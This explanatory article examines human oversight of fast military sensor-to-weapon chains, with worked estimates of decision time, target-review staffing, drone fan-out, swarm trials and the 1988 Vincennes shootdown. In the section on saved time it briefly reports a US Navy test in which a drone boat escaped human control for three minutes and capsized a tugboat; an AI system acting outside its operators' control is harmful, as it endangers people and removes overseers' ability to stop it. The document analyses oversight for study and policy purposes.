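# Human oversight of fast, tightly linked sensor, decision-support and weapon systems

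## How does a sensor-to-weapon chain work, and where can a person act in it?

Human oversight of a weapon system covers the ways people approve, monitor, stop or correct an attack that machines help carry out. It predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. For decades, navies and air defence forces have used computers to link radars to missiles, because a fast incoming missile leaves a crew little time to confer. Tighter links leave people less time to notice a mistake and act on it.

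"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence that runs from detecting an object to attacking it and assessing the result. The effector, at the far end of the chain, is whatever acts on the target, such as a missile, gun, jammer or armed drone. Between the sensor and the effector there is usually a decision support system, software that filters, classifies or ranks information, or recommends an action, for a person who decides.

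Air defence at sea is a good example of the chain because engineers have described it openly and in detail. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) groups the parts of a warship's combat system under "detect", "control" and "engage". Most of the human judgement occurs in "control", which covers identifying objects and deciding whether to attack them.

### One contact, from first alarm to last look

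A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, describes a fictional attack on a guided missile cruiser at two in the morning, about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast. The tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, is on watch among dozens of displays. An alarm sounds on the equipment that detects signals from other radars. The equipment compares the signal with a stored library of emitters and displays a symbol that shows the source's direction but not its distance. Moments later, the long-range radar picks up a faint return, and the two readings together give a position.

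At this point the machines have given the officer a location and an estimate of the radar type. The officer can still do almost anything, including inform the captain (as the officer in the story does at once), put another sensor on the contact, ask a neighbouring ship, or wait. But the officer cannot react to an object that the sensors missed.

The system next turns the readings into a track, its running record of one object. The track holds the object's position and speed, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its particular type and, where possible, whether it is friend or foe. Each track should correspond to one physical object, but Bath describes how the software can attach a measurement to the wrong track when objects fly close together, sensors have biases, or networks deliver data late or with gaps. The software also smooths the measurements. Heavy smoothing predicts well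 over a long time but copes badly with an object that turns, while light smoothing follows the turn but is noisier. Most combat systems use both, with heavy smoothing for the decision to engage and light smoothing for jobs such as handing the target over to the missile's own seeker. The decision to fire therefore relies on the estimate that is slower to register a manoeuvre. An operator can question a track, but first needs a reason to doubt it.

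Identification comes next. The combat system holds what the Navy calls doctrine, preset rules that determine how it responds to sensor information, including what further evidence it needs before it labels a track hostile. Whoever sets those rules makes part of the decision long before the alarm. On the night, the officer can seek more evidence, dispute the label, or add context that the software largely lacks. Bath reports that, as of 2020, combat systems did little to combine intelligence warnings and general context numerically with the ship's own sensor data, so people did most of the work of connecting a track with the previous night's intelligence report or an airline timetable.

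When several objects approach at once, a person or a machine has to rank them. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count prioritising targets among the tasks that existing weapons automate. The ranking can affect how the radar divides its time. Most weapons need a more precise track than ordinary surveillance provides, so the radar has to spend longer on the object and update its track more often, which leaves less time for other objects. An officer who changes the ranking may therefore change what the ship's radar can track as well as what the ship shoots at first.

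Then the system matches weapons to targets, by what could stop the threat, what remains in the magazine and what is likely to work. Ships defend themselves in layers, from long-range missiles down to guns and jamming. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every threat in a raid:

P(whole raid destroyed) = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^T

Here p is the chance that one layer destroys a given threat, L the number of layers and T the number of threats. The formula assumes that all attempts are independent, which is optimistic. With five threats and an illustrative 70 per cent chance per layer, three layers destroy the whole raid about 87 per cent of the time, two layers about 62 per cent and one layer about 17 per cent. By this rough estimate, if an officer waits for better identification until the outermost layer is no longer usable, the chance of destroying a real raid falls from 87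 to 62 per cent, but the same wait may save everyone aboard if the contact is an airliner.

Before launch, a person can refuse the engagement, put it on hold or choose another weapon. The US Army display standard *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)* has one symbol for an automatic engagement that is on hold and another for a "hold fire", which either an operator or the system can impose. The engagement schedule shifts as new data arrive, so the next engagement on the list can change while someone is reading it.

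After launch, the remaining control depends on the missile. Some missiles receive updated target data by radio link, some receive steering commands, and some are "fire and forget" missiles that guide themselves. A military glossary, the *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, defines hold fire as an emergency order to stop firing on a target and to destroy any missiles already in flight. Destroying a missile in flight this way requires a working link to it, so if the missile can no longer receive signals from the ship, the launch is in practice the last point at which anyone can act.

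The last step in the chain is assessment, when the crew checks whether the shot worked, for example by tracking the target on radar to see if it falls or by checking whether a hostile emitter has stopped transmitting. If the crew can be confident of a kill, later defensive layers can save their shots. A person can order another shot or call it off at this stage, but a wrong identification is usually discovered too late to help.

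### Loose links and tight links

Errors in such a chain spread, and the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) supplied the standard terms for this, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that one component can interact with others "outside the normal production sequence" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal*), whether or not anyone designed it to. As a result, no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do, according to the *Normal Accidents* summary on PSNet, a site run by the US health agency AHRQ. Perrow's book defines tight coupling as the absence of any "slack or buffer or give between two items".

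Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, lists the signs of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the order of the steps is fixed, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those that designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay, reorder and improvise. Coupling is separate from complexity. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure spreads but everyone understands it. A university is complex, but its loose coupling lets it replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. Perrow places weapon systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

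On a loosely linked warship, a radar operator might call out a bearing, a plotter might mark it on a board, and an officer might study the board and telephone an order to a separate gun crew. This is slow, and people mishear each other. But each handover gives another person a chance to check the information, and anyone along the line can ask for a repeat.

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, is the opposite case. *Aegis Combat System*, by the Navy's own engineering organisation, NAVSEA, describes it as the first fully integrated combat system, with radar, computer programs, displays and launchers designed as one. Elsewhere NAVSEA says it shortens the path from detection to engagement to seconds, and according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its radar can track more than 100 targets. People passing reports by telephone could not match that. But a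 wrong identity on a track can also reach the ranking, the weapon choice and the displays of other ships almost at once. A second operator who checks the label may not catch the error, because both screens draw on the same track. Perrow's entry calls this kind of shared dependence a "common-mode connection" and lists it as a mark of complex systems.

Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because events are fast and only those at the top can see the whole system, but complexity favours control by the people on the spot, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He found no clear solution short of massive and inefficient redesign. On a ship, the choice is between preset doctrine and the judgement of the officer on watch.

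That may be too pessimistic. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, an engineering critique that takes many of its examples from aerospace, argues that the theory underestimates what design can achieve. Perrow's own entry contains a counterexample in air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling. Weapon designers can add slack too, and putting an engagement on hold adds a little, but the enemy's missile keeps approaching during the hold.

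### What happens if the person does nothing

The usual labels for the human role are easiest to understand by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system fires only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts and nobody can intervene. A distracted crew risks being hit in the first arrangement and shooting down the wrong aircraft in the second.

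The second arrangement is common in defence against sudden attack. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had such a supervised mode, for attacks too fast for a person to answer shot by shot. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how an operator of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles, can quickly switch it to automatic engagement when too many missiles approach. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system, which also has more than one operating mode, among weapons that can engage without a trigger pull for each shot.

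The person's remaining work is to set goals for the automated system, monitor it and intervene when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. This term describes the person's job, unlike the loop labels, which describe what the system does by default. A tactical action officer who activates a doctrine rule at midnight and watches the screen until four exercises supervisory control for the whole watch, even if the rule never triggers a shot.

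The labels also mislead when people apply them to whole machines. Scharre and Horowitz argue that "autonomous" means nothing until someone specifies the task. They compare a toaster with a landmine. Both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop once activated, and their risks differ only because of what the switch does. A cruiser may build tracks without human approval but still require a person's consent to fire.

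Policy can move a weapon to a different category without changing its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator in the field still had to make the final decision on each target, which is a human in the loop.

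DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Defense Department should stop evaluating AI by these labels and instead examine how, and to what extent, people keep control of a process. A person's position relative to one decision does not show this. The criticism is fair, because an officer who approves a shot after two seconds, relying on a wrong track, still counts as "in the loop". But the labels seem worth keeping because they make clear what the weapon will do when the operator is confused, busy or dead, which general talk of control tends to obscure.

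### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a finer description in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. The model applies to the cruiser roughly as follows.

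| Stage | On the ship | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding and measuring the object | An operator points the sensor and reads the screen | The radar searches, detects and divides up its own time |
| Analysing information | Building the track, identifying the object | An officer weighs the evidence | Software applies identification rules |
| Choosing an action | Ranking threats, choosing a weapon | An officer picks target and weapon | Software picks both under preset rules |
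| Carrying out the action | Launch, guidance, abort | A person fires and can call off the attack | The system launches on schedule and guides the missile |

The older scale, which Sheridan devised with William Verplank, had ten levels in a single line from manual to automatic. Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 paper for the STS Roundtable, objects that a single line can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. He grants that the four stages are a refinement, but thinks they still suggest that full automation is the goal.

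On a ship, people can control the third and fourth stages while the first two are almost wholly automatic, a division that the loop labels don't capture. The officer then makes a real choice, but bases it on a picture that no person assembled. Decision support systems operate mainly in the middle stages. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military systems that turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture and then generate and rank courses of action. All of this happens before anyone gives an order, and it leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over contrary evidence.

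Parasuraman and colleagues judge how far to automate each stage mainly by the effect on human performance, because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. For example, an officer who no longer plots contacts has to judge whether the automated plot is right, often without the familiarity that came from plotting them by hand.

### Is it a team?

Militaries increasingly describe this division of labour as human-machine teaming. A 2018 concept note from the British Ministry of Defence used the term for the effective integration of people, artificial intelligence and robotics into warfighting systems. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, define a team more precisely, as one in which a feedback loop changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, an operator gives a drone its rules of engagement, the drone classifies targets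 without direct help, and its output alters what the operator does next. An artillery piece does not qualify under this definition because it produces no information or behaviour of its own that the gunner must take into account.

Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, think that most such uses of "team" make the word meaningless. They note that the British wording would cover a drone operator whose camera software highlights vehicles, which needs no new concept. Members of a team in the sociological sense share an understanding of the situation, communicate in both directions and reassign tasks as events unfold. Rickli and colleagues place real systems on a continuum from tool to teammate. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to flag objects in surveillance footage, is near the tool end. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a piloted one, is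 further towards the teammate end but does not reach it. Others they cite would reserve "team" for people and avoid language that makes machines sound human.

A human factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed did not accept the sociological standard, and thought it fruitless to hold machines to the requirements of human teams when the two are so different. That is probably right for interface design, but the word "team" also shapes what a crew expects. A human colleague who sees the officer misread a contact may speak up, because the colleague has some idea of what the officer believes. A combat system that applies preset rules to a track has no model of what the officer believes, so if its track is wrong and the officer trusts it, nothing in the arrangement will prompt the officer or the system to stop.

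## How much time does a person have for each decision?

The decision window is the time left for human judgement after subtracting the delays of the sensors, the software and the weapon. An officer who doubts a track can act on that doubt only within this window. For a missile that comes over the horizon, the window depends on the missile's speed and the distance at which it appears. For a long list of targets, it depends on the number of reviewers, and for a group of drones, on how often each one needs help. The worked examples use assumed round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any particular weapon or campaign.

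### One fast missile

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A standard approximation gives the distance, in kilometres, at which the missile comes into the radar's line of sight:

horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√h1 + √h2)

Here h1 is the height of the antenna and h2 the height of the missile, both in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in a normal atmosphere. With an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 27.6 km away.

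Suppose the crew wants to intercept the missile no closer than 5 km from the ship. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers the 22.6 km in between in about 75 seconds. The machines need part of that time. Assume 8 seconds for the radar to build a firm track, 3 seconds for the launch and 8 seconds for the interceptor to fly out 5 km, or 19 seconds in all. The crew has the rest:

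decision window = (27.6 km − 5 km) / missile speed − 19 s

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 22.5 kilometres in 75 seconds. The machines use 19 of those seconds, which leaves the crew about 56 to decide. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the same distance in 25 seconds and the crew has about 6. Tripling the speed cuts the crew's time to roughly a ninth because the machine time stays the same.

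Small changes in conditions can greatly change the time available to decide against the faster missile. If it flies at 2 metres instead of 5, the window shrinks to between 2 and 3 seconds. Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds about 14 seconds against the slow missile but less than 5 against the fast one. Cutting the machine delays from 19 seconds to 14 adds 5 seconds against either missile, which nearly doubles the time available against the fast one. If four missiles arrive together and one officer has to judge each separately, even the 56-second window allows 14 seconds per missile.

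The interceptor's flight can take much longer than 8 seconds when the crew engages further out. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman work through a case in which a ship detects a missile at about 56 km and needs 10 seconds to react. An attacker at the speed of sound covers 3.43 km in that time, and one at three times that speed covers 10.28 km. An interceptor that also flies at the speed of sound meets the slower attacker about 26 km from the ship, after flying for 76 seconds. If the ship fires a second interceptor 5 seconds after the first, it arrives only 2.5 seconds after the first, so the crew has to order it more than a minute before knowing whether the first one hit. If the crew waited for the result and then fired at once, the second interceptor would meet the attacker about 13 km from the ship.

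All of this assumes that the crew knows a missile is coming. According to a timeline on Station HYPO, a naval history blog, an Iraqi aircraft attacking the American frigate *Stark* in 1987 launched its first Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 km), two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. The same lookout later reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the weapons. The crew had more time than in the slower of the two examples, but most of it passed before that officer knew about the missile.

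Another ship or an aircraft can give the crew more time by detecting the missile earlier and sharing its track. But Ousborne, writing for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that each ship still needs its own last layer of defence against sea-skimming missiles, because ships may not be positioned to protect one another. A crew relying on that last layer may well have only the 6 seconds.

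Six seconds is enough to press a button, but hardly enough to read a display, notice something odd and check it against another source. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, consider what to do as hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, reduce the available time towards zero. They prefer a human in the loop, because having to give consent keeps the operator engaged. They make an exception when almost no time is left, where the alternative is a human on the loop, who can veto the system's action. The example supports that exception, but an operator who cannot assess a missile in 6 seconds also cannot judge in that time whether to veto. Putting the human on the loop therefore protects the ship better but adds little human judgement.

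### A thousand targets in a day

An attacker working from a target list mostly chooses the pace. If a headquarters wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours and each needs 20 minutes of review, the reviews will take 20,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the headquarters needs 14 reviewers working at all times without pauses, or about 28 people on 12-hour shifts.

Fourteen reviewers are too few in practice. They can supply 20,160 minutes a day, which leaves 160 to spare, enough for eight more reviews. If 30 unexpected targets come in during the morning, they add 600 minutes of work, and the team needs almost four days to clear the backlog. Quiet spells don't help, because reviewers can't save idle minutes for later.

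Planners therefore leave slack. At 80 per cent load the headquarters needs 18 reviewers, who could clear the same 30 extra targets in about two and a half hours. The standard queueing formula for several reviewers sharing one queue, developed from A. K. Erlang's work, gives the average time a target waits before review begins. It assumes that targets arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the 20-minute average.

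| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99% | about 2.9 hours |
| 15 | 93% | about 12 minutes |
| 16 | 87% | about 5 minutes |
| 18 | 77% | about 1 minute |

The waits in the table are long-run averages. With 14 reviewers, the queue would still be growing at the end of the first day, so waits in a one-day operation would be shorter than the table gives. But adding one reviewer to a team of 14 shortens the wait far more than adding one to a team of 17, and a headquarters that plans to keep its staff fully occupied will fall behind as soon as anything unplanned happens.

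A team that falls behind can turn targets away, find more staff or review faster. Reviewing faster is the easiest because nobody has to ask permission. Five reviewers can get through 1,000 targets in 24 hours if each review takes about 7 minutes. Some press reports of recent targeting describe reviews of 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

None of this measures what happened in any real campaign. A planning staff may have approved most of the targets weeks or months before the first strike, so the review on the day only has to check whether anything has changed. Some targets take two minutes to review and others take days. Early approval helps by moving the work to a calmer time, but the building and the people in it may change before the strike. A useful estimate would therefore include the time spent on both the original review and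 the later check, and a daily strike rate measures neither.

### Several vehicles, one operator

An operator who supervises several drones has to divide attention between them, and researchers in robotics have tried to calculate how many are too many. They call the number that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure along with neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully while its operator ignores it. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the formula

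fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If the robot keeps working while the operator gives it commands, its activity time is the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can run unattended for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of interaction, one person can run 7 vehicles. If each vehicle stops while it receives its orders, the number falls to 6. Olsen and Wood illustrate the difference with a car and a factory robot. A car moves while the driver steers it but can be left unattended for almost no time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot stands idle for a day of setup and then runs for weeks.

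In one study, researchers first tried to measure neglect time by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high, because real users saw trouble ahead and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot and gave it shorter tasks than it could manage. The operator of an armed drone has more reason to keep watching, and would presumably leave it alone for even less of the time its software allows.

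Interaction time is also less stable than the formula implies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer as robots are added, and remembering probably does too. In the example, if each extra vehicle adds 2 seconds to every interaction, the number of vehicles one person can control falls from 7 to 5.

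Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the example gives 4 vehicles. A vehicle waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything.

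Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on missions to destroy air defence sites. Three people used each of four designs. One design showed the schedule as a table of text and another as a graphical timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on how to avoid them. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy elsewhere and 264 seconds because the operator had not realised that they needed attention. When the researchers included these waits, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36 per cent for the design in which the drones fired by themselves, and by up to 67 per cent for the others.

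The percentages are rough because there were only three people per design. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both the easier missions (63 per cent) and the harder ones (72 per cent), so that finding seems more solid. A faster interface would therefore reduce only the smaller part of the waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell point out that even the corrected formula gives an upper limit, and they cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, an operator with 7 vehicles is always busy, since 7 interactions of 20 seconds fill the 140-second cycle. Keeping to the 70 per cent limit would allow 4 vehicles, even with no waiting. The limit may not hold for the target reviewers, but if it did, 1,000 targets a day would need 20 reviewers instead of 18.

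Both formulas use averages, so they assume that the vehicles need help at different times. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) notes that simultaneous demands from several robots create bottlenecks. If all 7 vehicles call at once, the operator reaches the first immediately and the last after 120 seconds, with an average wait of a minute. If an enemy radar has just come on and each vehicle needs a new route within 30 seconds, the operator can reroute only one in time. Neglect time then no longer matters, and the number of vehicles that one person can handle is the deadline divided by the interaction time.

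In combat, vehicles will often need help at the same time, because one jammer, storm or ambush affects all of them. A fault in shared equipment does the same. In one of the American swarm trials, the mobile network that linked the vehicles failed repeatedly, and restarting it meant restarting every vehicle.

### A hundred robots and one commander

Those trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms of small ground robots and drones at army training sites built like towns. The trials seem to contradict the arithmetic. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* At the final exercise in November 2021, one person in a virtual reality headset commanded about 80 to 90 real vehicles on the main days, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

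The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) were above the threshold for overload. The share was 16 per cent in the first 35 minutes on a day with important visitors, when the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken period of overload came later that morning and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover more than 60 km in that time.

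The 3 per cent figure warrants caution. Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the headset had no eye tracker, so the team used a model to estimate visual workload. On the other hand, stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort, and the commander on the visitors' day mostly reported a lower workload than the sensors indicated.

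The trial shows that one trained person can direct the movements of a large swarm, but not how many attacks that person could judge. The commanders did not steer vehicles or judge them one by one. The team had written mission plans beforehand, and a single command could send dozens of vehicles to survey a set of buildings. Vehicles that blocked each other tried to clear the blockage themselves before the commander stepped in. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes how hard this was with a planned launch of 250 vehicles from a small area. Other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The targets were printed tags that a camera could read and software could look up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter or a civilian.

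DARPA's OFFSET programme also worked towards using larger numbers of vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose final trial tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles in tactical manoeuvres.

Real swarms also change size as vehicles crash or reinforcements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload. When the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones, accuracy showed little pattern, but after a decrease people tended to report more effort than a swarm of that size normally required, as if the earlier strain had carried over. When the size changed by eight drones, accuracy fell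 after every increase and rose after every decrease.

In the comparison clips, the swarm had stayed the same size. Hunt and colleagues had not predicted the accuracy result, and they acknowledge that software could in practice do most of the task, which was pure monitoring. Still, an ambush or a batch of reinforcements could produce a sudden change of eight drones, and the operator would have other things to decide at the time.

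*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that as robots become more autonomous, the person's role has to change from control to command. A commander states the purpose of a mission, sets limits and accepts a level of risk, and subordinates work out the details. This fairly describes what the OFFSET commanders did. One person can run a hundred vehicles because most of the decisions about each vehicle no longer reach that person. Human subordinates share an understanding of the mission with their commander, but Hepworth and colleagues give only a mixed verdict on how far machines can meet the principles of this style of command.

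### How experts decide in seconds

Experienced people can do more in a short time than one might expect from the arithmetic. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions. They found that most of the commanders had considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognises a familiar type of situation, which brings to mind the cues that matter, the goals that make sense, what to expect next and a usual response. The expert then imagines carrying out that response and acts on it if no problem appears. If one does, the expert adjusts the response or moves on to the next option.

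A ship's officer might see an aircraft leave a civilian route, descend and speed up, and recognise the pattern of an attack. The officer would then expect it to keep descending, so a climb would be a reason to think again. An expert who decides quickly in this way can still catch an error, provided that the display shows the climb and there are a few seconds left to notice it.

The method depends on having learned the right patterns. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was far more sceptical of intuition, agreed in a joint 2009 paper that people should trust intuition only where the environment is regular and they have had enough practice with clear feedback. Fire commanders see many fires, but most naval officers never face a real missile attack. They learn the pattern mainly from exercises, where an attack is much more likely than on an ordinary patrol, so they may become too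 quick to conclude that they are under attack.

Faster decisions also tend to be less accurate, because there is less time to gather evidence. Suppose that each look at the evidence takes 2 seconds and points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and that the officer goes with the majority. Three looks fill the 6-second window against the fast missile and give 78 per cent accuracy, while nine looks take 18 seconds and give 90 per cent. Later looks add less than earlier ones, so an extra 10 seconds improves accuracy much more for a crew that has 6 seconds than for one that has 56.

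Repeated looks at a track improve a decision only if the looks are independent. An officer who looks nine times at the same mislabelled track will get the same wrong answer each time, and may feel surer after each look. Extra time helps when the crew uses it to get different evidence, such as a radio call or a report from another sensor.

### Who gets the saved time?

Supporters of automation say it gives people more time to think by freeing them from routine work. Critics reply that commanders will use the saved time to strike faster. Both can be right, as the target list shows.

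Suppose that 15 of the 20 minutes of review go on collecting information and 5 on judging it, and that new software cuts the collecting to 3 minutes. The time for judgement is then

judgement per target = total review minutes / number of targets − 3 minutes

With the original 20,000 minutes and 1,000 targets, the software lets reviewers spend 17 minutes judging each target instead of 5. If the commander raises the number of targets to 2,500, they have 5 minutes again, and at 4,000 they have only 2. The number of targets the commander chooses to strike therefore determines whether reviewers have more or less time for each judgment than they had before the software.

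Missile defence is different because the enemy sets the pace. If software cuts 5 seconds from the machine delays, the attack doesn't speed up, so the crew's window grows from 6 seconds to 11. The crew could use the extra time to intercept the missile further out, but the time saved doesn't create more incoming missiles to deal with. The claim that automation gives people time is therefore strongest for defence against an attack already under way and weakest for an attacker who chooses the targets and when to strike.

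The public evidence on offensive targeting favours the critics, though it consists mostly of statements. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Stanley said the work had previously involved eight or nine systems, in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right". Few people would want that routine work back, but Stanley presented the gain as a better way of "closing a kill chain", which benefits the operation but may not benefit the reviewer. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the approach to Lyngaas as "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

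Commanders have a serious reason to want speed, because the side that observes, decides and acts first has an advantage. A mobile launcher, for example, may leave before a slow headquarters finishes its review. With such targets, as in missile defence, the enemy partly determines how much time there is to decide. The case for speed is much weaker for a fixed building, which will still be there after another 15 minutes of checking.

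Speed also makes mistakes harder to stop. The opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) cites a US Navy test in which a drone boat escaped human control for only three minutes and capsized a tugboat. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that rely on AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

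People don't necessarily use free time to watch for errors, even when no commander is pressing them for more strikes. In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, participants whose software warned of busy periods and suggested fixes spent their free moments trying to perfect the schedule. They then lost track of the drones, and under the heavier workload their drones waited in longer queues than those of participants with the plain timeline.

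Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions". In the example, that would be true whether a person had 17 minutes to judge each target or 2. Records of how many minutes reviewers spent on each target before and after the software arrived would do more to settle the dispute than any of these statements.

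## What went wrong when crews had only minutes or seconds?

A longer decision window does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had about four minutes to judge an approaching aircraft, several times the 56 seconds in the slow-missile example. They shot down an airliner with 290 people on board, although the ship's computer had its correct altitude.

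### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis combat system, was inside Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, uses the official inquiry and later research to reconstruct what happened next. When Iran Air flight 655 appeared on the radar, operators mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. As it approached, the crew reported that it was descending, which suggested an attack, but it was actually climbing. The ship fired two missiles and killed everyone on board.

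The official inquiry, led by William Fogarty, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's rising altitude. Investigators and congressional hearings identified human error under stress as the main cause. They attributed the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending to "scenario fulfillment", in which a trained group expects a particular event, here an Iranian air attack, and unconsciously ignores or reinterprets information that does not fit.

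In a 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Ann Dotterway gave a more mechanical explanation. Each tracked object has a number, which the crew uses to request information about it. The *Vincennes* had the airliner as track 4474. The *Sides*, a ship operating with it, had entered the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis may have switched the airliner to that number automatically, without alerting anyone. By the time the crew asked for an update on 4474, the computer had given that number to a US Navy aircraft that, unlike the airliner, was descending, to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

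Someone may also have read the wrong figure. An approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, and a hurried operator could have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the Navy's Aegis combat system, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast a target was climbing or descending. Without it, controllers in combat had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads. RCA's managers had some good reasons to refuse. The display had little room, crews already had a lot to read, and the shape of the radar beam could distort the calculation. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator.

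Jaffe's indicator might well have saved the airliner if an operator misread range as altitude. But if the crew asked about track 4474 and got an answer about the wrong aircraft, the indicator would have reinforced their mistake. An alert whenever the computer changed a track number would have been more useful, and Ding argues that Aegis should have had one.

Ding also thinks later research has undermined scenario fulfilment as an explanation. That seems too strong. An officer who expects an attack is less likely to question a report that an aircraft is descending, whatever produced the report. The officers of the *Vincennes* had reason to expect an attack, because Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate *Stark* the year before.

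The inquiry cleared the captain, Will Rogers III. Critics, including David Evans in a 1993 case study, argue that his aggressive pursuit of Iranian gunboats added to the time pressure. The political scientist Scott Sagan called the Navy's "hair trigger" rules of engagement a "permissive cause".

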